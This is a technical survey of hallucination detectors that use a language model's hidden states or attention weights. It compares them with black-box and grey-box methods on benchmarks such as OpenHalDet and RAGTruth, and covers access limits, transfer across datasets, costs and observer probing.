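# Limits of hallucination detectors that read a language model's internals: access, transfer across datasets, and conflict with external evidence

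## What do internals-based hallucination detectors read, and what counts as a hallucination?

Large language models sometimes produce text that is false or has no basis in the documents the user supplied. Researchers call such output a hallucination. A hallucination detector gives each answer a higher score the more likely it is to contain a hallucination, so that a system can flag or rewrite the doubtful ones. Many detectors work on the finished text, while internals-based detectors use the numbers that the model computes while generating each word. Internals-based detectors need no search engine, and a simple one adds very little computation. Whether those numbers contain the information needed to detect hallucinations depends partly on how one defines a hallucination.

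### From prompt to answer

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Connecticut and replies "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

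Each layer changes a token's vector twice. First, attention computes a weight for every token up to and including the current one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Each layer computes many sets of these attention weights in parallel, one per "attention head", and the weights in each set add up to one. When the model processes "is", some head may put most of its weight on "Connecticut". Then a feedforward network changes each vector separately. The resulting vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

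After the last layer the model converts the newest token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer A to a prompt Q is the product of these steps, which Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, write as

P(A | Q) = ∏ P(q_j | q_1, …, q_(j−1)),

with the product running over the answer's tokens q_j.

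Detectors differ in which parts of this process they use. A black-box detector uses only the text, a grey-box detector also uses the token probabilities, and a white-box detector needs the hidden states or attention weights.

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence is, alone, a poor guide to whether the sentence is true. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found that OPT-6.7b, an older open model, assigned "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", largely because the false sentence is shorter. Hidden states provide far more data. Llama 2 7B produces 640 of them for a 20-token answer, or about 2.6 million numbers, which a detector has to reduce to one score.

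A model also computes hidden states for text it only reads, so an experimenter can give it a sentence written by a person or another model and inspect those states. The detector therefore need not use hidden states from the generator, the model that wrote the answer.

### False, or unsupported

The word "hallucination" covers both factual errors, which are false claims about the world, and faithfulness errors, which are claims that the supplied source does not support, whether or not they are true. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) includes both in one definition. Orgad and colleagues use the word more broadly for every mistake a model makes, including biases and failures of common sense. They also cite an earlier review that found 31 distinct frameworks for the concept.

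The difference matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches documents, places them in the prompt and asks the model to answer from them. Fetched documents can be wrong. For example, a passage might say, "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. Workers finished it in 1899." The true year is 1889. A model given this passage might write any of the following four sentences.

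| Answer | True? | Relation to the passage | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower stands in Paris. | Yes | Supported | None |
| Workers finished the tower in 1899. | No | Supported | Factual |
| Workers finished the tower in 1889. | Yes | Contradiction | Faithfulness |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower. | Yes | Baseless addition | Faithfulness |

A perfect detector of factual errors would flag only the 1899 answer, while a perfect faithfulness detector would flag only the 1889 answer and the one about Eiffel's company. Only the Paris answer would pass both. When the passage is correct, a wrong date is both a factual error and a faithfulness error, so the two senses of hallucination are easy to confuse.

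The last two rows also differ from each other, because a contradiction is a claim that a sentence in the source denies, while a baseless addition is a claim that the source neither supports nor denies. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) further splits each category into evident and subtle cases. In one evident contradiction, a news report said that most of the injured people travelled to Kathmandu by road, but the model wrote that they were airlifted. In a subtle baseless addition, a recipe called for onions and the model wrote "cooked onions".

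Under their rules, a claim missing from the source counts as a hallucination even if it may well be true. Annotators gave these cases a separate tag, which applies to 13.5% of the spans they marked. Conversely, *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) counts an incorrect answer as faithful if it agrees with its context. Some tests deliberately use this distinction, such as FaithEval, which *HalluLens* (2025) describes. Some of its contexts contradict common knowledge, and the model should still answer from them.

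### Training a probe

The most common way to use hidden states is with a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state and returns a probability. To build one, an experimenter collects answers labeled as hallucinated or sound, runs each through the model and saves one hidden-state vector h per answer.

That means choosing a layer and a token. The usual choice is the answer's final token, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no earlier token's hidden state can draw on the whole answer. Another option is to average over all the answer's tokens. Orgad and colleagues instead probe the tokens that determine whether the answer is correct ("Hartford" in the example), which they locate with the help of a language model.

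The probe itself is usually logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. When w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5; when it is 2, p is 0.88; and when it is −2, p is 0.12. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction an answer's hidden state lies. Training adjusts w and b to push p towards 1 for hallucinated answers and towards 0 for sound ones. The standard method minimises the average penalty, which is −log p for a hallucinated answer and −log(1 − p) for a sound one.

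For Llama 2 7B, this means fitting 4,097 parameters, often to no more than a few thousand examples. A probe with that many parameters can fit chance patterns in its training data, so the experimenter must test it on held-out answers. The experimenter must also choose the layer using data separate from the test set, because the best of 32 test scores will be high partly by luck. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, tries each layer and keeps the one that ranks answers best on a development set.

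### The hypothesis behind SAPLMA

The probe in *LUMOS* adapts SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. They hypothesized that a model's hidden states encode whether a statement is true, because truth helps predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text will probably correct the misconception. After "The Earth orbits the sun", it will more likely move on to other planets. A model could carry this information and still write falsehoods, because it commits to one token at a time and, once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", has few true ways to finish the sentence.

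To test the idea, they assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For five of the topics, they filled in sentences from tables and made the false versions by borrowing a value from another row, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They fed each statement to a model and took the final token's hidden state from one of five layers. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, which is more complex than logistic regression. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning what true sentences about a particular topic look like.

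Accuracy averaged 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B, where guessing gives 50%. The same classifier scored 54% on vectors from BERT, an older text encoder. This is decent evidence for some signal that carries across topics, though the averages for the two language models are slightly inflated because each comes from whichever of the five layers scored highest on the test topics. Accuracy also varied a good deal by topic, with Llama 2's best layer reaching 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements.

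A harder test used 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written and three people had fact-checked. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and the most accurate layer was the 28th instead of the 20th. Azaria and Mitchell had no explanation for this change.

SAPLMA is explicitly meant to judge truth "without respect to a specific input", so its hypothesis concerns factual errors. It predicts that the Eiffel Tower answer 1889 should register as true, even with 1899 in the prompt.

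### Measuring a detector with AUROC

SAPLMA struggled on the model-written sentences partly because of its threshold. At the usual 0.5, the classifier labeled about 70% of the sentences true, when roughly half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, about 0.88. On the remaining sentences, this raised accuracy for the 28th layer from 64% to 71%.

To avoid this dependence, most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a detector gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three sound ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each sound one gives nine pairs. The hallucinated answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and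 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

With a threshold of 0.5, the same detector classifies only four of the six answers correctly, because it misses the hallucination scored 0.4 and flags the correct answer scored 0.6. If every score were halved, that threshold would flag nothing and accuracy would drop to three in six. The AUROC would still be 0.89 because the order of the answers would not change.

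An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1.0 is a perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank answers backwards. SAPLMA's 28th-layer classifier scored 0.76 on the sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote, which looks better than the 64% accuracy of the same predictions. The choice of token also affects the score. In Orgad and colleagues' experiments with Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia questions, a probe on the last generated token reached 0.71 and one on the exact answer token reached 0.85. AUROC does not provide a threshold, so anyone who deploys a detector still has to pick one, and a threshold that works well for one set of answers may work badly for another.

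### The datasets, and who labelled them

A detector's AUROC also depends on who wrote the answers in the test set and who labelled the hallucinations. For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 prompts to six language models and kept all 17,790 replies. The prompts cover three tasks: answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, describing a local business from structured data, and summarising news. Two human annotators read each reply and marked unsupported spans as either conflict or baseless information. They agreed on 91.8% of replies and 78.8% of spans.

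For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) instructed ChatGPT to write wrong answers. Each of the 10,000 question-answering items contains a passage, a question, a right answer from an existing dataset and a plausible wrong one, such as "U.S. Highway 70" where the passage has Highway 60. Another 20,000 items cover dialogue and summarisation. The labels for these 30,000 items come from the instruction to ChatGPT rather than from human judgments of each item. Only a further 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies have human labels, with three people labelling each reply.

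A detector may perform better or worse on paired examples, which have a prepared right answer and a prepared wrong one, than on answers that a model wrote freely. The same dataset can provide either kind of test. *CHORD* (2026), for example, takes HaluEval's questions and passages, has models write their own answers, and uses ChatGPT's wrong answers only to help with evaluation.

HaluBench, which Ravi and colleagues published with *Lynx*, has about 15,000 items from six sources, including HaluEval and RAGTruth. For the other four, GPT-4o made small changes to correct answers so that the answers no longer fit the context. Human annotators checked 200 items and agreed with the labels on 94% of them.

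*TruthfulQA* prompts contain no source passage, so the benchmark tests for factual errors. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions to invite popular misconceptions. One question asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They also wrote the true and false reference answers and judged the models' replies themselves. A reply of "No comment" counts as truthful.

TriviaQA and SQuAD are older question-answering datasets that contain no model answers. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) has about 95,000 questions and answers by trivia enthusiasts, with supporting documents gathered afterwards. SQuAD has questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages, with human answers. To test hallucination detection on either dataset, researchers have a model answer the questions and compare its answers with the reference answers. Orgad and colleagues mostly used automatic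 matching rules for this comparison. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, had Llama 3 70B judge the SQuAD answers, and the OpenHalDet benchmark uses GPT-4o-mini for all 17 of its datasets. Two studies that report an AUROC "on TriviaQA" may therefore have no labelled answers in common.

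## Which detectors need hidden states or attention, and does the extra access pay?

A company that runs an open model on its own servers can save the model's hidden states, but customers of a closed model receive only text and sometimes token probabilities. Many users therefore cannot use white-box detectors, which matters only if these detectors are better than the alternatives.

### What each method has to read

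The simplest black-box method, verbalised confidence, asks the model to rate its own answer between 0 and 1. SelfCheckGPT samples several more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they contradict the original one. Grey-box methods add token probabilities. The best-known is perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(y_t)),

where p(y_t) is the probability the model gave to token t of an answer with T tokens. Averaging over the tokens removes most of the advantage that short sentences have when one compares raw probabilities.

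Most white-box methods use hidden states alone. Like SAPLMA, PRISM trains a classifier on labelled hidden states, but it first adds a prompt meant to make truthfulness easier to detect in those states. MIND generates its training labels automatically. HaloScope starts from unlabelled answers, estimates which are hallucinated from the layout of their hidden states, and trains on those estimates. CCS (Contrast-Consistent Search) takes hidden states in contrasting pairs, such as a claim marked as true and the same claim marked as false, and searches for a direction along which the probabilities for the two versions add up to one. ICR Probe also needs attention weights.

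| Method | Signal | Extra answers to generate | Labels for training | Is a closed API enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | Stated confidence | One short rating | None | Yes |
| SelfCheckGPT | Agreement among sampled answers | Several | None | Yes |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | None | None | If it returns token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of sampled answers | 5 to 10 | None | Yes, in the discrete version |
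| SAPLMA | Hidden states | None | True or false | No |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | None in use, 10 per training question | Semantic entropy, not truth | No |
| EigenScore | Hidden states of sampled answers | 10 | None | No |
| CCS | Hidden states of contrasting pairs | None | None | No |
| HaloScope | Hidden states | None | Guessed by the method | No |
| MIND | Hidden states | None | Built by the method | No |
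| PRISM | Hidden states after a guiding prompt | None | True or false | No |
| ICR Probe | Hidden states and attention | None | Hallucinated or sound | No |

Detectors made for retrieval-augmented generation also vary in the access they need. Lookback Lens uses attention weights, LUMINA uses hidden states, and ReDeEP uses both. *SEReDeEP* (2025) adds a semantic entropy probe to ReDeEP and so needs the same access. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) fine-tune the generator together with a small detection network, which requires control of the model's weights. RAGAS, HDM-2 and LettuceDetect need only the source and the answer as text.

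### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aim to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When asked repeatedly for the capital of Connecticut, a model should name the same city every time if it has learned the answer, but may name several if it has not. Token probabilities do not measure this directly, because they also reflect uncertainty about wording, such as whether to write "Hartford" or "It's Hartford".

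The method samples N answers and sorts them into clusters by meaning. To do this it uses a separate natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence implies another. Two answers share a cluster if each implies the other. If a fraction p_k of the answers falls into cluster k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k.

If all ten answers mean Hartford, the entropy H is 0. If six mean Hartford, three mean New Haven and one means Bridgeport, H is 0.90, using natural logarithms. If the answers name ten different cities, H is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

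Counting answers in this way gives the discrete version of semantic entropy. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, which makes it a grey-box method. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, note that the discrete version performs well and works with black-box models. Even so, Ridder and colleagues list semantic entropy as a white-box method, along with perplexity. This is a mistake under the definitions used here, since neither method uses hidden states or attention weights. A good result for semantic entropy is therefore no evidence that reading a model's internals helps.

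The main drawback is that sampling multiplies the computation needed for generation by five to ten. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of the entropy, which needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance.

Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats consistently. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on models that answer questions about medical images. Given an image of a cecum, the 32-billion-parameter model Lingshu answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples and "Cecum" in the other two, a split with a discrete entropy of only 0.50. At least 80% of the samples agreed in 20.4% of Lingshu's hallucinated answers and in 8.9% of hallucinated answers across all five models.

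### Predicting the entropy from one pass

Kossen and colleagues asked whether a hidden state already contains the information that repeated sampling brings out. For each training question they had the model answer once and saved one hidden state h. They then sampled ten more answers at a high temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, and computed the semantic entropy H. To turn H into a yes-or-no label, they chose the threshold that minimised

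Σ_low (H − mean_low)² + Σ_high (H − mean_high)²,

so that the values within the "low" group and within the "high" group lay as close together as possible. Logistic regression then learned to predict the label from h. At test time the probe needs only one answer, and it never needs to know which training answers were true.

Across models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, these probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.95. They did only slightly worse when applied to the last token of the prompt, so a system could use them to decline a question before generating an answer. Some of the highest scores came from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these have few possible meanings, so a probe can do well there just by recognising that kind of question.

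A better test of the idea used TriviaQA questions with and without a passage containing the answer. Adding the passage raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted entropy also fell, even though its training prompts had no passages, so the probe responds to changes in the model's uncertainty and not just to a question's topic. But a model that confidently copies a false passage should also have low entropy, so a probe trained to predict entropy would miss the error. The probes were also somewhat worse at detecting hallucinations than entropy measured directly from ten sampled answers.

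### EigenScore

EigenScore, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, needs both repeated sampling and hidden states. It replaces the clustering step with geometry. For each of K = 10 sampled answers, it takes the last token's hidden state from the middle layer and subtracts the mean of that vector's own entries. The dot products between these K vectors form a K-by-K matrix Σ, and the score is

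E = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σ_i log λ_i,

where I is the identity matrix, the λ_i are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI, and α = 0.001 keeps them above zero. If the answers mean much the same, their vectors nearly coincide, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are close to α, so E is very negative. Answers with different meanings spread the vectors out and raise E. With just two answers whose vectors have length 1, E is about −3.1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are at right angles.

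A repeated error would give a low score here too, so Chen and colleagues also clip the most extreme 0.2% of activation values at each end, which they expect to make the model less overconfident. On three models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, EigenScore beat lexical similarity, a black-box method that compares the wording of the samples, by up to 8.9 AUROC points on SQuAD. Perplexity did best on TriviaQA, where most answers are a word or two long.

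That advantage over lexical similarity disappears in OpenHalDet, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, where lexical similarity has the higher average on all four main models, by 0.04 to 4.1 points. OpenHalDet's implementation uses five samples instead of ten and the last layer instead of the middle one, so this does not refute the original result. It suggests that hidden states add little to sampling unless the settings are right.

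### The ICR score

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, look at how each layer changes a hidden state instead of at the state itself. ICR stands for "information contribution to residual stream", the residual stream being the running vector to which each layer adds its changes. For token i at layer ℓ, the total change is

Δx_i = x_i(ℓ) − x_i(ℓ−1),

which is the sum of what attention and the feedforward network added. One might simply measure how large each part is, but the feedforward network works on attention's output, so part of its contribution may only reinforce what attention brought in.

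The ICR score therefore compares the change with the attention weights. It computes how far Δx_i points towards each token j in the context,

p_ij = (Δx_i · x_j) / ‖x_j‖,

and converts these values with a softmax into a distribution P that adds up to one. A second distribution, A, comes from the attention that token i pays to the same tokens, averaged over the layer's heads. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

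ICR = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(A‖M), with M = (P + A)/2 and KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M).

The calculation uses only the tokens that receive the most attention. Suppose there are two, "capital" and "Connecticut", and attention puts 0.1 on the first and 0.9 on the second. If the change points towards them in the same proportions, the score is 0. If the proportions are reversed, the score is 0.53 with base-2 logarithms, out of a maximum of 1. Zhang and colleagues interpret a high score to mean that the feedforward network, which supplies much of a model's parametric knowledge, dominated the change. This is plausible, but the score does not measure the network's contribution directly.

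ICR Probe averages its score over tokens, which leaves one number per layer, and feeds those numbers to a small neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.84. It beat five other methods, including SAPLMA and semantic entropy probes, in ten of the twelve model-dataset combinations.

In an ablation on Gemma 2, replacing the attention weights with equal weights for all tokens lowered AUROC by 3 to 6 points, so most of the signal came from the hidden states. On HaluEval, for example, AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.80.

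These results have not carried over well to OpenHalDet, where ICR Probe averages 0.59 to 0.61. The gap is large on SQuAD, where it scored 0.75 to 0.81 in the original experiments but 0.50 to 0.55 in OpenHalDet. The two studies used different models, prompts and labels, and Li and colleagues chose the version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. Nobody has yet established which of these differences explains the lower scores.

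### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Such disagreements are why a shared benchmark is useful. Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets covering question answering, RAG, summarisation, mathematics, code and tool use. For each dataset and model, every detector scored the same answers. They split each dataset 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets, so the trained detectors were always tested on the kind of data they were trained on. The table gives average AUROC multiplied by 100.

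| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box average | 66.07 | 67.64 | 60.56 | 61.79 |
| Grey-box average | 66.47 | 67.76 | 64.61 | 65.16 |
| White-box average | 65.91 | 69.05 | 64.97 | 65.75 |
| Best without internals | 69.25 (SelfCheckGPT) | 73.19 (perplexity) | 71.77 (self-evaluation) | 70.59 (self-evaluation) |
| Best white-box | 75.45 (MIND) | 78.42 (SAPLMA) | 75.68 (SAPLMA) | 75.67 (MIND) |
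| Worst white-box | 56.67 (CCS) | 57.40 (CCS) | 58.54 (HaloScope) | 57.92 (HaloScope) |

Self-evaluation asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of the reply.

The best white-box method beats the best method of any other type by 4 to 6 points on every model. On average, however, white-box methods come last on Llama 3.2 3B and lead by at most 1.3 points on the other models. Their averages are lower because they fall into a strong group and a weak one. On Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA, PRISM, MIND and the semantic entropy probe average 77.6, while EigenScore, CCS, HaloScope and ICR Probe average 60.5.

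Li and colleagues trained all four methods in the stronger group directly on hidden states with hallucination labels. They did this even for MIND and the semantic entropy probe, whose original designs avoid such labels. Labels do not guarantee success, since ICR Probe also had them and fell outside this group, but no method without them scored close to the best. Because none of the black-box or grey-box methods were trained on the labels, the 4 to 6 points measure the value of internals and labelled data together. Separating the two would require a text classifier trained on the same answers, which OpenHalDet does not include.

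The same problem affects a much larger gap that Lawal and colleagues report. Their one white-box detector, ReXTrust, beat the best alternative by 19.5 AUROC points on average over five models. Of the nine detectors, they trained only this one, on up to 2,400 labelled answers per model from the same endoscopy dataset.

The benefit also depends on the task. On the RAGTruth prompts, the best white-box method led by 7 to 9 points on all four OpenHalDet models. On news summaries from Llama 3.2 3B, however, SelfCheckGPT reached 70 and no white-box method passed 63. In a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B, a white-box method came first on all seven datasets, but the lead ranged from 13 points on SQuAD to less than 0.1 on the coding dataset MBPP.

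Semantic entropy scored surprisingly low, averaging between 58 and 62. Perplexity beat it on all four models without requiring extra answers. On the mathematics dataset GSM8K, semantic entropy was close to chance, possibly because two worked solutions rarely imply each other sentence for sentence, even when they reach the same number. Each solution would then form its own cluster. Li and colleagues also used five samples and a different inference model than usual. Lawal and colleagues also found semantic entropy near chance, on models that give answers of a few words.

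Two features of OpenHalDet are reasons for caution about all these numbers. The GPT-4o-mini labels are based on comparison with reference answers, even for programming tasks where the code could have been run, and they do not separate factual errors from faithfulness errors. The benchmark also uses the test set to choose the direction of each score, so a detector that ranks answers backwards is scored as if it ranked them correctly. No result can therefore fall below 50, which inflates the results of weak detectors, especially on small datasets. HumanEval, for example, has only 33 test answers for Llama 3.2 3B, and the 95% interval for perplexity there runs from 30 to 77.

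### What the detectors cost

Li and colleagues also timed the detectors on Llama 3.2 3B with up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. Counting the time to collect the signal, perplexity took 4.5 seconds, SAPLMA 4.6 and PRISM 4.8. ICR Probe took 13 seconds and MIND 84. EigenScore, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy took between 434 and 444 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating five extra answers per question.

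Sampling time therefore matters far more than the time spent reading hidden states. The semantic entropy probe took the longest, 453 seconds, because its training also requires sampled answers. Once trained, it scores an answer in under a millisecond.

The timings exclude the work of labeling training examples. In these small runs, with about 60 training examples per dataset, SAPLMA's average AUROC was 58 and perplexity's was 77. Those figures are very rough because the test sets had only about 20 answers. Still, SAPLMA averages about 72 on the same four datasets with the full data, so it probably needs more than a few dozen examples to be worth using.

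### Closed APIs and the size of the models tested

Commercial APIs for closed models do not return hidden states or attention weights. Zhang and colleagues list the restriction to open models as a limitation of ICR Probe, and it applies to every white-box method in the access table. Providers can still read their own models' internals.

API support for token probabilities can differ between providers and between models from the same provider, so a grey-box detector may stop working when a product moves to a new model. An API may give probabilities only for the chosen token and a few alternatives. That is enough for perplexity but not for the exact entropy over the whole vocabulary, which some grey-box methods use. Where an API gives no probabilities, discrete semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and verbalised confidence can still be used. Verbalised confidence needs the least computation of the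 three, but it averaged only 58 to 64 in OpenHalDet.

The research also provides little evidence about the largest models. Chen and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues went up to 9 billion. The largest models that Kossen and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested were Llama models with 70 billion. These experiments don't show whether the lead of the best probes grows or shrinks in the far more capable models that people use through closed APIs.

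### Running a white-box detector

Even someone who controls the model may need to limit which hidden states they store. A detector that needs one vector per answer requires little storage. For Llama 2 7B, each vector takes 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, or about 80 megabytes for 10,000 answers. Saving every layer and token of a 20-token answer takes about 5 megabytes, or more than 50 gigabytes for 10,000 such answers, so it helps to choose the layers and tokens early. By default, OpenHalDet saves a few middle layers and the last few tokens.

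Attention weights are harder to handle because their number grows with the square of the text's length. Lawal and colleagues left out most white-box methods for this reason, as some of their models turn each image into about 2,400 tokens. With 32 layers of 32 heads each, the full attention maps for 2,400 tokens contain 5.9 billion numbers, or about 12 gigabytes. A detector that uses only the rows for a 20-token answer needs about 100 megabytes. But fast inference code such as FlashAttention computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full map, so getting even those rows requires slower code or a second calculation.

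Numeric precision can matter too. Operators often compress a model's weights to 8 bits or fewer to save memory, which slightly changes its hidden states. A probe trained on full-precision states may then have a threshold that no longer fits, so it is safer to train the probe on states from the compressed model. Lawal and colleagues did this, running all their models with 8-bit weights. EigenScore is sensitive to small rounding errors because it takes logarithms of eigenvalues close to zero. Li and colleagues do that step in 64-bit arithmetic.

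A trained probe is also specific to one model. Its weights apply to particular entries of that model's hidden states, and in another model those entries may be used differently or the vectors may have a different length. Fine-tuning can change the states even when the architecture stays the same. When Ridder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B jointly with their detection network, the AUROC for separating hallucinated from sound tokens in its middle layer rose from 0.79 to 0.90. After an update, the operator should therefore retest the probe and expect to refit it. Refitting requires new answers from the updated model and, for the methods that did best in OpenHalDet, labels for those answers.

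## Can an open model stand in when the generator's internals are closed?

In observer probing, an open model (the observer) processes the source, the question and the generator's answer, and a probe judges the answer from the observer's hidden states. The method needs only the finished text from the generator, which customers of a closed model have, so it works on answers from both GPT-4 and Llama.

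### From finished answer to score

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, apply this idea to retrieval-augmented generation. Their detector, the Grounding Probe, scores an answer in four steps:

1. Join the retrieved passages, the question, the marker "Response:" and the answer into one text of at most 4,096 tokens.
2. Run the observer over this text once, without generating anything, and save the hidden states from one middle layer.
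3. Average the hidden states of the answer's T tokens, h = (1/T) Σ h_t.
4. Apply a linear probe to h.

The average leaves out the source and question tokens because they are the same whether or not the answer is sound. The source still affects the average, since each answer token can attend to it.

The probe in step 4 is logistic regression with some preparation:

z = (h − μ)/σ, x = Wᵀz, p = sigmoid(w·x + b).

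Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each entry of h over the training set, used to put all entries on the same scale. The matrix W keeps the top 512 principal components, the directions along which the training vectors vary most. Everything before the sigmoid is linear, so it can be combined into a single set of weights on h, and scoring takes less than half a millisecond. The observer's pass over the text takes longer, on average 60 milliseconds for a 3-billion-parameter observer and 198 for a 14-billion one on an A100 GPU. A probe on the generator's own states saves most of that time.

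Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on 15,090 RAGTruth answers, labeling an answer as hallucinated if the annotators had marked any span in it. The probe therefore learns to detect faithfulness errors.

### Results on RAGTruth

The test set has 2,700 other RAGTruth answers, 450 from each of six generators. AUROC rose only slightly with the observer's size, from 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B to 0.884 with Qwen2.5 7B, 0.888 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B. Summaries were the hardest task for every observer, with AUROCs of 0.770 to 0.838, compared with 0.858 to 0.880 on the other two tasks.

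These totals make the probe look somewhat better than it is, because the generators hallucinate at very different rates. Suppose a detector based its scores only on which model wrote an answer, giving every Mistral answer a high score and every GPT-4 answer a low one. Its AUROC would be about 0.76 on those 900 answers, but 0.5 on either generator alone. Ranking each generator's answers separately is a fairer test, and this table gives the results for the 14-billion-parameter observer.

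| Generator | Share of answers hallucinated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Average of the six | | 0.857 |

Detection scores are lowest for the two closed models, for which an observer is most useful. The GPT-4 score is imprecise because only 42 of its answers contain a hallucination. The usual threshold of 0.5 works badly on both models. F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught, falls from 0.76 on the whole test set to 0.40 on these two.

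Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer whether any part of the answer lacked support, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73. They used a single untuned prompt, whereas the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled answers, so the gap is partly due to the labels, as in OpenHalDet.

### Generators that the probe has not seen

The training data also includes answers from all six generators. To find out how much this matters, Rathmayr and colleagues refitted the probe without each generator's answers in turn and tested it on that generator. With training sets of equal size, average AUROC rose by 0.002 to 0.004, depending on the observer.

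That version is an incomplete test, because a probe trained without GPT-4's answer to a prompt may still have been trained on the other five generators' answers to it. When they also removed the test prompts from training, leaving out a generator changed AUROC by −0.003 on average and by −0.018 to +0.013 for individual generators. A further control, which separated the effect of the missing generator from the effect of having fewer training examples, gave a change of +0.001. They conclude that an unseen generator lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02.

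This is good evidence for generators that resemble the five used in training. But three of the six generators are Llama 2 models and two are OpenAI models, so only Mistral was tested without another model from its family in the training data. All six also date from 2023. Newer models may make fewer and subtler errors, and these experiments can't show how well the probe would detect them.

### What the probe needs, and what it stays tied to

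The choice of tokens and layer makes a large difference. The table gives AUROC from cross-validation on 5,000 training answers. These scores can be compared with each other but not with the test results above.

| Hidden state | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer average, middle layer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Answer average, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
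| Second-last answer token, best layer | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last prompt token, best layer | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

Averaging probably helps because an unsupported phrase can occur anywhere in a long answer. The last prompt token would be expected to score low because it comes before the answer, but its score is lower than one might expect given that the prompt reveals the task and hallucination rates in the test set range from 18% to 64% across tasks. The best middle layers were just past the midpoint of the stack. Rathmayr and colleagues tried only the upper half, and for Llama the best layer was the lowest they tried, so a lower one might do better.

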